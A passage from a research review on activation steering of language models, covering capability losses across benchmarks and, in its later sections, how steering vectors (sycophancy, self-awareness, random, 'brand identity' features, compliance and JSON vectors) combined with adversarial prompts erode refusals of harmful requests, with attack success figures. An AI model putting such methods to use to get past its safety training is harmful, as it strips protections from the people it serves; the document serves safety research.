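| 2 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

Raising the steering strength from 0 to 2 changes the behaviour from mostly undesired to mostly desired and lowers accuracy by four percentage points. Accuracy falls by 24 points between strengths 4 and 8, while the desired behaviour increases very little.

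Wolf and colleagues tested the predictions on Llama 2 13B. Using vectors built from 128 pairs of texts, they made the pretrained model less harmful and less racist, and the chat version more harmful and more racist. With the same vectors applied, they asked the models 100 questions each on international law, medical genetics and computer science. The behaviour scores followed S-shaped curves, while accuracy peaked near zero strength and fell on both sides in roughly the predicted shape. A strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the sign of the behaviour score, with a moderate loss of accuracy. Tests on programming problems gave similar results.

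The numerical agreement was looser. Fitting the curves and measuring the changes in the model's scores directly gave different ranges for the constants. For the behaviour curve, fitting gave a rate of 0.5 to 3 and direct measurement gave 0.1 to 0.4. For helpfulness, fitting gave 0.33 to 0.66 and direct measurement gave 0.1 to 0.4. The theory seems to capture the shape of the trade-off better than its size, so a developer cannot use it to work out which strength is safe for a particular model.

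### Where the trade-off breaks down

The quadratic decline in performance depends most heavily on the third assumption, that the noise on unrelated questions has no preferred direction. If the steering vector overlaps with something the question needs, it may raise all the wrong answers relative to the right one. These shifts don't cancel, so the decline is proportional to the steering strength from the start. With $P_0 = 0.6$, a shift of 0.1 in favour of every wrong answer lowers the probability of the right one by about 0.024, while balanced noise of the same size lowers it by only 0.0012. Vectors for hallucination or refusal are obvious candidates for such overlap, since they bear directly on whether the model gives a correct answer. The favourable trade-off therefore applies only to side effects on unrelated abilities, and doesn't show that the model's refusals will stay intact.

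The limit on helpfulness also holds only with probability $1 - 2/T$ for a question with $T$ likely answers. The exceptions are questions where the noise raises or lowers the right answer more than all the others. With four likely answers, the probability is only one half. Steering can improve some individual answers, but the predicted decline appears in the average. Wolf and colleagues show that at very high steering strengths, the average can be no better than guessing.

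The theorem also proves less than people tend to say it does. It gives an upper limit on the probability of the right answer, and that limit curves downwards as steering gets stronger. But the limit starts above the true probability, so the true probability need not fall with it. If the unsteered model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, the limit at zero strength can be 0.75, and the probability could stay at 0.6 under weak steering without contradicting the theorem. Taimeskhanov and colleagues partly fill this gap. They prove that in a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly, the average prediction error on that data (the logarithm of perplexity) rises with the square of the steering strength near zero. Such a model already has the lowest error it can reach, and the error curve is flat at its lowest point, so a small step in any direction raises the error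 only slightly, if at all. Eleven real language models showed the same U-shaped curve around zero strength on ordinary web text.

At large steering strengths, both halves of the trade-off fail. Normalisation stops the change in the last layer's activation from growing in proportion to the steering strength, which breaks the first assumption. Accordingly, Taimeskhanov and colleagues find that the prediction error levels off instead of continuing to rise quadratically. This limit on growth also undermines a guarantee that Wolf and colleagues derive from their first theorem, that a large enough strength will secure the desired behaviour against any adversarial prompt, because the guarantee requires $\delta$ to grow to whatever length is needed. In Bas and Novak's experiment, the target traits faded at high multipliers as the text became incoherent.

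Finally, the basic results are about single-token answers. Wolf and colleagues extend them to longer answers by applying the argument at every step, but small losses compound over a long text. If steering reduced the probability of a correct continuation by half a per cent at each step, a chain of 200 steps that all had to be right would keep about 37 per cent of its original chance of success. A steering strength that looks harmless on multiple-choice questions could therefore seriously damage a long calculation or a program.

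## How much general capability survives steering?

The linear-quadratic trade-off implies that some range of steering strengths changes behaviour with little loss of capability, but it does not determine how wide that range is in a real model. Measuring it requires deciding how much loss to accept and which tests to use. Raj specified both. For each behaviour, he looked for the largest change that steering could produce within a fixed loss of accuracy, a limit he calls the behaviour-capability frontier. He then tested the chosen settings on new questions.

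### Choosing a strength within a loss budget

Raj applied CAA to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. He tried both to strengthen and to weaken each of seven behaviours, which makes 56 cases. His selection rule had four steps:

1. Pick the layer by its effect on behaviour alone. Raj tried multipliers of +1 and −1 at every layer, took the nine layers around the best one, and tried multipliers from −2 to 2 at each of them.
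2. At the chosen layer, measure how each multiplier changes accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene).
3. Compute a 95 per cent confidence interval for each change in accuracy, and reject any multiplier for which the lower end of an interval exceeds the permitted loss. Raj used budgets of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points.
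4. From the remaining multipliers, take the one that changes the behaviour most. Zero is always available, so the procedure can end in no steering at all.

In symbols, let $G(\alpha)$ be the change in behaviour in the intended direction, $L_k(\alpha)$ the lower end of the interval for benchmark $k$, and $\varepsilon$ the budget. The rule picks

$$\alpha^* = \arg\max_{\alpha}\; G(\alpha) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_k L_k(\alpha) \ge -\varepsilon$$

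Raj then fixed the layer and multiplier and tested them on questions not used to select them. A setting passed if the behavioural effect was still clearly above zero and the scores on all three benchmarks were still within the allowed limits.

| Loss budget | Cases (of 56) in which some steering qualified | Survived on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
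| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings kept their behavioural effect on new questions, but only nine stayed within the budget. Results also differed by model, with 8 of Mistral's 14 settings and 12 of Qwen's surviving at the 3-point budget. For the settings that survived, the data made a loss larger than the budget unlikely, but the model may still have lost some capability.

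The figure at 1 point is low partly because of sample size, as Raj acknowledges. If steering changes 2 per cent of a model's answers from right to wrong and another 2 per cent from wrong to right, overall accuracy stays the same, but with 1,500 questions the confidence interval extends about one point on either side of the measured change. A harmless setting would therefore fail the 1-point budget about half the time on a single benchmark, and it has to meet that budget on all three.

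Raj's controls show that the behavioural effect comes from the learned directions. Besides random vectors of the same length, he tried two stricter controls. The first kept the contrast pairs but randomly swapped the labels within pairs before averaging. The second scaled random vectors until they disturbed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. The average gain from these controls was between −0.011 and 0.014 in every model, against 0.081 to 0.168 for the real vectors. Because these comparisons measured behavioural gains and not benchmark losses, they don't show whether the damage to capability is equally specific to the learned directions.

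Steering one of the seven behaviours also shifted the others slightly. At a relative strength of 0.20, the average shift in another behaviour's probability was about 0.036 at the most sensitive depth and at most 0.016 at the other depths tested. The angle between two behaviours' steering vectors correlated weakly with the direction of the shift (0.29) and hardly at all with its size (0.04), so a developer cannot rule out such effects by checking angles.

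### Losses outside the protected benchmarks

Raj tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on two benchmarks that had not been used to select them. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of encyclopedia text, rose by 6.63 per cent on average, which means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token fell by about 6 per cent. GSM8K accuracy fell by 10.24 percentage points on average, more than three times the loss allowed on the protected benchmarks.

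The GSM8K result is less clear in individual cases than on average. Only 14 of the 56 cases showed a clear fall, and in the other 42 the confidence interval included zero. Those 42 cases are poor evidence that nothing was lost, because 64 questions are too few to detect a moderate loss reliably. If steering changes the outcome on one problem in five, the interval extends about 11 points each way, and the test would miss a true loss of ten points about half the time.

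All 56 cases used the same 64 questions, so their average loss is less informative than an average from 56 independent experiments. The losses tended to grow with relative strength, as expected if steering caused them, with a correlation of 0.57. For perplexity, the correlation was 0.82. Steering seems likely to reduce mathematical reasoning on average, but the loss could be well above or below ten points.

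### New topics and open-ended answers

A setting that protects capability could still fail to control the behaviour outside the questions used to build it. Raj's sycophancy data cover two subjects, politics and research on language technology, so he built vectors from one subject and tested them on the other, keeping the layers and multipliers he had already chosen. Sycophancy moved in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, and clearly in nine of them.

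The effect was often much weaker on the new subject than on the original one. Among the nine cases with a clear effect on the original subject, the median case kept 46.5 per cent of it on the new one. In Llama 3.1, a vector built from research questions reduced the probability of a sycophantic answer by 0.264 on those questions but by 0.070 on political ones. In Mistral, the corresponding vector made political answers slightly more sycophantic. Hallucination vectors did better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where they had the intended effect in seven of eight settings.

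In all of these tests, the model chooses between given answers. For sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, Raj also had the models write their own answers to 24 prompts each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4, without being told which answers came from a steered model.

| Behaviour | Steered down | Not steered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
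| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. The vector meant to reduce hallucination increased it about as much as the vector meant to increase it, possibly because steering in either direction makes the model recall facts less reliably. However, Raj used few prompts and did not check the scores against human ratings.

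Llama 3.1 was still generating text after 4,096 tokens on 7 of 24 prompts when steered to refuse less, and on 5 of 24 when steered to hallucinate more. Raj removed these prompts from all conditions before scoring, so the table leaves out the worst failures. The protected benchmarks could not have revealed this problem, because none of them requires a model to end its own answer.

### A study that found little loss

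Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They steered models towards high or low levels of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They built each vector from about 5,000 texts showing a high level of the trait and 5,000 showing a low level. While the model ran, they added the vector at two layers, one fixed for the trait and one chosen for each prompt. They used the highest steering strength that kept the average fluency rating at or above 3.5 out of 5.

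Bhandari and colleagues tested three models on MMLU and ARC-Challenge while steering each of five personality traits in two directions. They found no catastrophic loss and concluded that personality steering preserves knowledge and reasoning. The steering was strong. In Llama 3 8B, the gap between the "high" and "low" versions of a trait averaged 2.64 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives each model's average and worst change across the ten settings, in percentage points.

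| Model | MMLU: average | MMLU: worst | ARC-Challenge: average | ARC-Challenge: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −0.9 | −2.2 | −2.2 | −6 |
| Ministral 8B | −2.0 | −5.4 | −3.9 | −9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −1.0 | −3.9 | −2.6 | −6 |

The conclusion fits Llama's MMLU scores best. Ministral's MMLU score fell in nine of the ten settings, and its ARC-Challenge score also fell in nine. A developer who allowed a drop of at most 3 points, as in Raj's experiment, would reject several of these settings.

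The samples were also small. Most of Llama's MMLU scores are consistent with a test of about 218 questions. Bhandari and colleagues report using 500 questions for ARC-Challenge, but every one of Llama's scores is an even whole percentage, which would be very unlikely with 500 questions but is always the case with 50. If steering changes the outcome on one in ten of 218 questions, chance alone can move the score by about four points. Llama's average loss of 0.9 points on MMLU is compatible with no loss, but any single setting could have lowered its score by several points.

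### Steering with learned features

Unlike CAA, which takes its direction from contrast pairs, feature steering takes it from a dictionary of directions, called features, that a second network has learned. This network, a sparse autoencoder, rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features out of thousands or millions. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is active, and steer by adding its direction to the residual stream. If features correspond to single concepts more cleanly than contrast vectors do, feature steering might have fewer side effects.

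Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early test of steering on its own production model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic chose 29 features related to social bias and political views from a dictionary of 34 million and steered with each at nine strengths between −20 and 20. For all 29 features, MMLU accuracy changed little between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) shows a similar range for PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. In one example at strength 12, Claude wrote about elementary school teachers when asked to complete a sentence about a nurse.

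Anthropic calls steering strengths from −5 to 5 a "sweet spot", but that range is specific to the model and dictionary it tested. Small losses inside the range could have gone unnoticed because Anthropic estimated accuracy from only ten sampled answers per question, which made the scores fluctuate even near zero strength.

Steering had other clear effects within the same range. Moving a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised measured gender bias by 10 per cent and age bias by 13 per cent. Steering a feature for anti-abortion views increased the choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, while steering a feature about immigration changed it by only 3.9 per cent. So steady MMLU scores do not show that steering has changed only its target.

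Other results, from about the same time as Anthropic's study and later, have mostly been less encouraging. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that strengthening refusal in Microsoft's small Phi-3 Mini model lowered its scores on factual recall and reasoning. The model refused none of the benchmark questions, so excessive refusal cannot explain the lower scores. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found that features helped identify a model's reliance on patients' demographics, but steering with them did little to reduce bias in realistic clinical tasks.

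In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) report the largest losses. They tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns a plain description such as "be funny" into a set of feature changes. They used 14 descriptions and 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, and asked two Llama models to write out their reasoning before answering. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer for coherence and for how well it matched the description.

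| Model | Measure | Not steered | Auto Steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU accuracy | 64.1% | 46.3% |
| | Coherence (1 to 5) | 4.57 | 2.24 |
| | Match to description | 2.78 | 3.34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU accuracy | 85.5% | 73.4% |
| | Coherence (1 to 5) | 4.95 | 3.89 |
| | Match to description | 3.09 | 3.57 |

Sprejer and colleagues' headline figures show accuracy falling from 66 to 46 per cent in one model and from 87 to 73 per cent in another. These figures compare Auto Steer with putting the description in the model's prompt. Compared with the same model given no instruction, the losses are 17.8 and 12.1 points. The losses varied greatly with the target. In the smaller model, accuracy was 60.8 per cent when it was steered towards concise answers, 32.2 per cent for humorous ones and 24.7 per cent for educational ones.

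It is unclear how much of this is lost knowledge. Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag, and incoherent answers often lacked it. A model that worked out the right option but didn't tag it would therefore score the same as one that didn't know the answer. They argue that steering disrupts the reasoning itself, because less coherent answers were also less accurate, but the correlation was only about 0.3, and missing tags would produce some of it. They also tested only the tool's default steering strength, and acknowledge that a lower strength might do less harm. Their experiment is therefore good evidence about what a user of the default setting would have got, but weaker evidence about feature steering in general.

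### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree partly because they steer at different strengths. Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, compared CAA with three feature-based methods on Google's Gemma 2 2B, after scaling all the vectors to the same length. All four methods left MMLU scores near normal at multipliers below 50 and lowered them steeply between 50 and 150. Perplexity began to climb at about 40. Tests of the same method would therefore show little loss at a multiplier of 30 and a serious loss at 100.

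Safe multipliers also differ greatly between models. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, steered four models to write longer or shorter solutions and recorded when the output began to fail by never ending, repeating itself or stopping at once. They used vectors of length 1, so dividing the multiplier by the typical length of an activation gives the relative strength $\eta$.

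| Model | Largest multiplier with few failures | Typical activation length | Relative strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40 | 267 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 10.4 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 200 | 403 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 (shorter) or 8 (longer) | 9.4 | 0.64 or 0.85 |

The multipliers differ by a factor of 50, but the relative strengths differ by a factor of only about four to six. Using relative strength removes most of the apparent disagreement between these models, but a developer still cannot copy a safe setting from one to another. The limits can also be abrupt. When Bhandari and Wade steered for shorter solutions, the length fell by at most 12 to 30 per cent, and beyond that point the models produced nothing.

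Even at the same strength, the measured loss of capability can depend on how many tokens are steered. Bhandari and Wade first planned to measure capability with MMLU while steering only the latest token. This meant steering each multiple-choice question only once, just before the answer, and accuracy stayed flat at every strength. When they steered every token of the question as well, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.36. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) similarly reports that existing steering methods, when applied to every token, made a model answer MMLU questions with fragments of web addresses.

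This may help explain why protecting MMLU and ARC-Challenge did not protect GSM8K in Raj's experiment. His controller started steering at the beginning of the answer, so it probably steered very little on questions that need only one answer letter, but it steered every step of a written solution. HellaSwag, which scores every token of each possible ending, often limited the steering strength in three of his four models. Sprejer and colleagues found large losses on MMLU, but they had asked for written reasoning, which made it a long-answer test. A broader set of tests would expose more of these differences. For example, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combines MMLU with tests of language understanding, mathematics and instruction-following.

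Bhandari and Wade switched to GSM8K, with 200 problems per test. They steered three models towards positive or negative sentiment and compared them at the strength that produced half of the largest effect they could obtain. Scores fell by an average of 2 to 5 points per model, well below the ten points in Raj's experiment. But whenever the loss reached ten points, they weakened the steering to 40 or 30 per cent of the largest effect, which kept large losses out of the result. For comparison, compressing Mistral's weights to 4 bits each, a common way to save memory, lowered its score by 18 points before any steering.

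Many of the experiments are also too small to rule out a modest loss of capability. Bhandari and Wade calculated in advance that testing a single model on about 200 problems had almost no chance of showing that two losses in performance were within three points of each other, so they pooled results across models. If steering changes the outcome on one question in ten, it takes roughly 430 questions to measure the change in accuracy to within three points, and about 3,800 to within one. Soo and colleagues used 285 MMLU questions, Sprejer and colleagues 171 for each description, and Raj 1,500. A study that reports "no significant loss" on a few hundred questions may still have missed a loss that a developer would care about.

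Finally, a low score can result from how answers are marked. At high steering strengths, Soo and colleagues measured MMLU accuracy near zero, although guessing would give about 25 per cent. A model scoring that low has stopped choosing among the options, so its score is weak evidence of which facts it could still retrieve. Bhandari and Wade found a milder form of the problem in their own work. The program that extracted the final number from each GSM8K solution had misread some correct answers, and fixing it changed the marking of 1,644 solutions. Before the fix, one Llama run had appeared to lose too much accuracy to be included in the results.

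## Does a model's safety training survive steering?

Benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K contain hardly any requests that a model should refuse, so a controller could pass them all and still undo the model's safety training. To check for this, researchers have to send harmful requests to the steered model and count how many it answers. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* reports such an audit of six chat models: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B, and four sizes of Qwen2.5 from 3 to 32 billion parameters.

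### Steering towards ordinary traits

The audit used CAA vectors for nine traits, including openness, sycophancy, corrigibility and a preference for immediate reward. It left out refusal vectors because it was testing whether steering for other purposes would accidentally affect refusals. The harmful requests came from JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 requests covering harassment, disinformation, privacy violations and other categories. GPT-4o-mini classified the answers as safe, harmful or incomprehensible. The attack success rate excluded incomprehensible answers so that gibberish would not count as a successful attack. Each model received the requests alone and with each of two simple adversarial prompts meant to discourage refusals.

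Without steering, Qwen2.5 14B answered 4 per cent of the plain requests. Steering it towards "self-awareness" raised this to 42 per cent, and adding a simple adversarial prompt raised it to 80 per cent. With 100 requests, the margin of error on the 42 per cent figure is about ten points either way, so chance cannot explain the rise.

It is an extreme case, though. According to the audit, the changes from steering alone are typically below 15 points, and the averages are much smaller. The table gives the average size of the change in attack success, whether a rise or a fall, in percentage points over all nine traits and six steering strengths.

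| Model | Plain requests | First adversarial prompt | Second adversarial prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 4.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |

For the three larger Qwen models, steering did far more damage when the request also contained an adversarial prompt. A refusal threshold would produce this pattern. In the earlier example, a harmful request starts with a refusal coordinate of 4, and the model refuses above 2. An adversarial prompt alone lowers the coordinate by 1.5, to 2.5, and a steering vector alone lowers it by 1, to 3, so the model refuses in both cases. The prompt and the vector together lower it to 1.5, and the model answers. A developer who tests a steered model only with plain requests could therefore miss most of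 the lost protection.

The audit also concludes that larger models are more sensitive to steering. The evidence comes mostly from one family, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was less affected than the 14-billion one under the first adversarial prompt. The audit applied the same multipliers to every model without stating them as a fraction of activation size, so some of the difference between models may come from how strongly each was steered.

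### Refusals can fail while knowledge scores hold

Self-awareness steering barely changed Qwen2.5 14B's scores on two knowledge tests, so a developer who ran only those tests would have seen nothing wrong. At the highest positive strength, accuracy fell from 78.2 to 77.2 per cent on MMLU and stayed at 62.8 per cent on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions.

The audit ran both tests for three of the nine traits, at the strongest positive and negative settings, and concludes that steering preserves general capability. Ten of the twelve largest changes were below 5 points, but support for the conclusion varies across the individual scores.

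| Model | MMLU, not steered | MMLU, range when steered | Largest change on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.6 | 66.5 to 67.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0 | 22.0 to 22.0 | 1.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.6 | 51.1 to 56.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.1 | 42.9 to 58.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.2 | 75.0 to 78.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7 | 81.1 to 81.4 | 0.0 |

Without steering, Gemma does no better than guessing on MMLU, so its score could hardly fall and can't show whether steering preserved its knowledge. Llama 2 lost between 3.6 and 8.5 points in all six steered settings. A developer who, like Raj, accepts a loss of at most 3 points would reject all six. The largest change for Qwen2.5 7B was a gain of 12.3 points, which suggests that something other than a lack of knowledge was lowering its unsteered score.

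Oddly, each of the four Qwen models also has the same TriviaQA score, to one decimal place, in every setting. If steering had changed any answers, the gains and losses would have had to cancel out 24 times. More likely, steering barely affected these answers or was not active during the test. The best evidence that refusals can fail while knowledge survives is therefore the MMLU results for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, which lost at most about 3 points.

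### Overlap with the refusal direction

A trait's name is a poor guide to how steering towards it affects safety. Steering towards sycophancy generally made models answer more harmful requests, as one might expect. But steering towards coordination with other AI systems, which sounds at least as worrying, made them answer fewer.

Geometry was a better guide. For each vector, the audit computed the average change in attack success $A$ per unit of steering strength:

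$$s = \frac{A(1.5) - A(-1.5)}{3}$$

It then compared $s$ with the cosine of the angle between the vector and the model's refusal direction. Under the first adversarial prompt, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models, so vectors that pointed more strongly against the refusal direction raised attack success more. In the sixth, Qwen2.5 3B, the correlation was 0.15. Steering hardly changed that model's attack success under this prompt, which left little variation to predict, and the expected negative correlation appeared in its other two conditions. On plain requests, the correlations ranged from −0.78 to −0.96 across the six models.

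The fitted lines show how much an adversarial prompt adds. For Qwen2.5 14B, the slope was about −181 under the first adversarial prompt and −20 on plain requests. Leaving the intercept aside, a vector with a cosine of −0.1 to the refusal direction would raise attack success at strength 1.5 by

$$181 \times 0.1 \times 1.5 \approx 27 \text{ points}$$

with the adversarial prompt and by about 3 points without it.

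Each correlation rests on only nine vectors, so its exact value is uncertain, but the agreement across models and conditions makes a coincidence unlikely. When the audit removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, the average change in attack success shrank by only 11 to 25 per cent, depending on the model. Overlap with this one direction therefore accounts for only a small part of the damage, even though it predicts the damage well. A model may use several directions to decide whether to refuse, and a vector that overlaps with one may tend to overlap with the others. The later layers may also turn a shift along some other direction back into a shift along the refusal direction.

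### When steering makes a model refuse more

Because the effect depends on the angle, steering can also lower attack success. The largest fall in the audit was 50 points. Reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect, so steering a model away from sycophancy tended to strengthen its refusals. A developer who steers a model to be less flattering might get some extra protection against attacks.

But a lower attack success rate doesn't mean the model has better judgement. One of the vectors that strengthened refusal was for opposition to LGBTQ rights. It also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests in the Qwen models, while self-awareness steering reduced them. These vectors seem to change how readily a model refuses in general, without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

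Adding the refusal direction itself has the same drawback in a stronger form. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for the side effects of steering, did not test this method. It cites earlier findings that the method makes a model refuse every prompt, and its unsteered models already answered fewer than 5 per cent of harmful requests, which left little room for improvement. Steering towards refusal can also reduce a model's capability, as it did with Phi-3 Mini, which scored lower on factual recall afterwards.

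### Random directions and harmless features

Adding even a random vector can make a model answer harmful requests. Such a vector is almost at right angles to the refusal direction, so overlap with that direction isn't the only danger. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) added random vectors to Llama, Qwen and Falcon models and tested them on the harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Models that had answered none of these requests now answered some. The judge, a Qwen3 8B model, counted incoherent or repetitive answers as safe. A human check of 100 answers it labelled harmful confirmed 94 of them, so the effect isn't just gibberish that the judge mistook for compliance.

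The first version of the work, from September 2025, reported that this happened 2 to 27 per cent of the time, and the version revised in February 2026 reported 1 to 13 per cent. The main change was weaker steering. Korznikov and colleagues set the strength as a multiple, $\eta$, of the normal activation size. In their first large test they used 2.0 for Llama 3 8B and 1.5 for Qwen2.5 7B, so the added vector was longer than the activation it modified. The models answered an average of 17 and 10 per cent of harmful requests, respectively. For the revision, they chose strengths that left MMLU scores largely intact, such as 0.75 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.5 for Qwen2.5 7B, and the averages were 4.6 and 3.8 per cent, respectively.

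The revised figures are the better guide to practice, because few developers would deploy a controller that overwhelms the model's own activations. Even these steering strengths are high; Raj compared models at 0.20. The revision shows that strong random steering weakens refusals before it ruins MMLU scores, but it doesn't show how much effect weak steering would have.

Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, most of them unrelated to harm. In the first version of their paper, *The Rogue Scalpel*, they emphasized that these features raised the rate of harmful answers by 2 to 4 points more than random vectors did. The revised abstract calls the features' harmful potential "comparable" to that of random vectors, although the revised conclusion still reports an increase of 1 to 4 points. Either way, choosing a feature with a harmless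 meaning did not protect against harmful answers.

One of the most harmful features represented "brand identity", which a company might well use to adjust a chatbot's writing style. Korznikov and colleagues applied it through Goodfire's public interface at the default settings, and the model answered several harmful requests. Some answers opened with a disclaimer and then provided the harmful content. A scorer that looks for refusal phrases at the start of an answer could count these as refusals.

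The failures behind the average of 4 or 5 per cent are hard to find in advance. In the revised tests, 817 of the 1,000 features produced some harmful answers, but even the worst feature did so on only 35 of the 100 requests. A feature that produced harmful answers in one category of request was not much more likely than others to do so in a different category. If a feature causes failures on 5 per cent of requests, a developer who tests it on 20 requests chosen at random would see no failures about 36 per cent of the time. Random vectors also show only the harm that steering can do by accident. Vectors that Korznikov and colleagues built as attacks were about four times as harmful on average, and one reached a rate of 50.4 per cent on Llama 3.1 70B.

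The 30 most harmful features had an average cosine of only 0.027 with the refusal direction, about what unrelated directions would have. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that simple alignment with that direction is not the main cause of the harm, and suggest that steering interferes with the model's later calculations in a more complex way. This appears to contradict the audit, where overlap predicted the damage well. Both could be right, because the two groups used different vectors and strong enough steering can do harm with hardly any overlap.

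The toy example from earlier, with an activation of length 50 and a refusal threshold of 2, shows how. A random vector at a relative strength of 0.75 has a length of 37.5. With a typical cosine of 0.016, it moves the coordinate up or down by about 0.6. It also lengthens the activation to about 62.5, so normalisation shrinks every coordinate by a fifth. If the vector lowers the coordinate, a request that started at 4 ends at 2.7, and the model still refuses it. A request that started at 3 ends at 1.9, and the model answers it. Only borderline requests get through, and which ones are borderline depends on the model and the wording. That would fit the scattered failures that Korznikov and colleagues observed, though nobody has shown that real models fail for this reason.

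### Controllers that a developer might want

The vectors in *Steering Externalities* are closer to what a company would deploy. One makes a model less likely to refuse harmless requests. The other makes it answer in JSON, a structured format that other software can read. In Gemma 7B, compliance steering cut refusals of harmless requests from 18 to 1 per cent, and JSON steering raised the share of valid JSON from 69 to 81 per cent. The people who sent harmful requests could only type prompts and had no access to the steering.

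Compliance steering raised Llama 3 8B's attack success rate from 2 to 38.5 per cent on 400 plain harmful requests. This is unsurprising, since the vector was meant to suppress refusals and did not distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones. JSON steering raised Llama 2 7B's rate from 0 to 11.5 per cent, which is more worrying because a file format has nothing to do with safety. When an automated attack revised the requests, the same model's rate was 77 per cent without steering, 89 per cent with JSON steering and 95 per cent with compliance steering. Two other attacks also became more successful, by 4 to 14 percentage points, but each was tested on only 50 requests, so the smallest difference amounts to two requests. The ICML 2026 version of *Steering Externalities* adds vectors that improve truthfulness and reasoning, and reports that they erode refusals too.

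The measured loss depends heavily on the scorer. Two automatic classifiers measured the percentage of a second set of harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Classifier | Not steered | Compliance steering | JSON steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | General refusal detector | 85 | 79 | 75 |
| | Safety-specific judge | 90 | 83 | 86 |
| Llama 3 8B | General refusal detector | 25 | 11 | 23 |
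| | Safety-specific judge | 86 | 30 | 83 |
| Gemma 7B | General refusal detector | 85 | 53 | 70 |
| | Safety-specific judge | 90 | 68 | 85 |

Depending on the classifier, the unsteered Llama 3 refused either a quarter of these requests or most of them. Steering reduced measured refusals in every case, whichever classifier was used. The safety-specific judge measured losses of only 3 to 5 points from JSON steering, so the damage on plain requests may be modest.

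### The first few words of an answer

*Steering Externalities* explains these losses by how a model begins its answer. Because a model writes one token at a time, the probability of an answer $y$ to a request $x$ splits into two factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_{1},\dots,y_{k} \mid x)\;\times\;P(y_{k+1},\dots,y_{T} \mid x,\, y_{1},\dots,y_{k})$$

The first factor covers the opening $k$ tokens, and the second covers the rest. According to an earlier hypothesis, safety training acts mostly on the first factor. It teaches the model to open with an apology when a request is harmful, and a text that opens with an apology naturally continues as a refusal. If something pushes the model into a different opening, the rest of the answer tends to follow from that opening, because training changed the later tokens much less.

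A small shift at the start can then decide the whole answer. Suppose a model can open with only an apology or a helpful phrase, and the apology's score is 3 higher. The softmax formula gives the apology a probability of 0.95. If steering lowers its score by 4 relative to the helpful phrase, that probability falls to 0.27. A JSON vector could do this without affecting anything related to harm, because JSON answers start with a bracket rather than an apology.

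The work tested the account by comparing the predictions of steered and unsteered models token by token on 125 harmful answers. The gap was largest over the first few tokens and then settled at a lower level, as the account predicts. But this shows only where steering changed the predictions most, and the gap was also largest at the start of harmless answers.

A second piece of evidence is weaker. In a two-dimensional plot of Llama 3's internal activations, compliance steering moved 60.8 per cent of harmful requests to the harmless side of a dividing line, and JSON steering moved 58.2 per cent. If crossing the line made the model answer, both kinds of steering should have reduced refusals by similar amounts. Yet in the table above, JSON steering lowered Llama 3's refusal rate by only 2 or 3 points, while compliance steering lowered it by 14 or 56. The plotting method can also distort distances,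 as the paper acknowledges.

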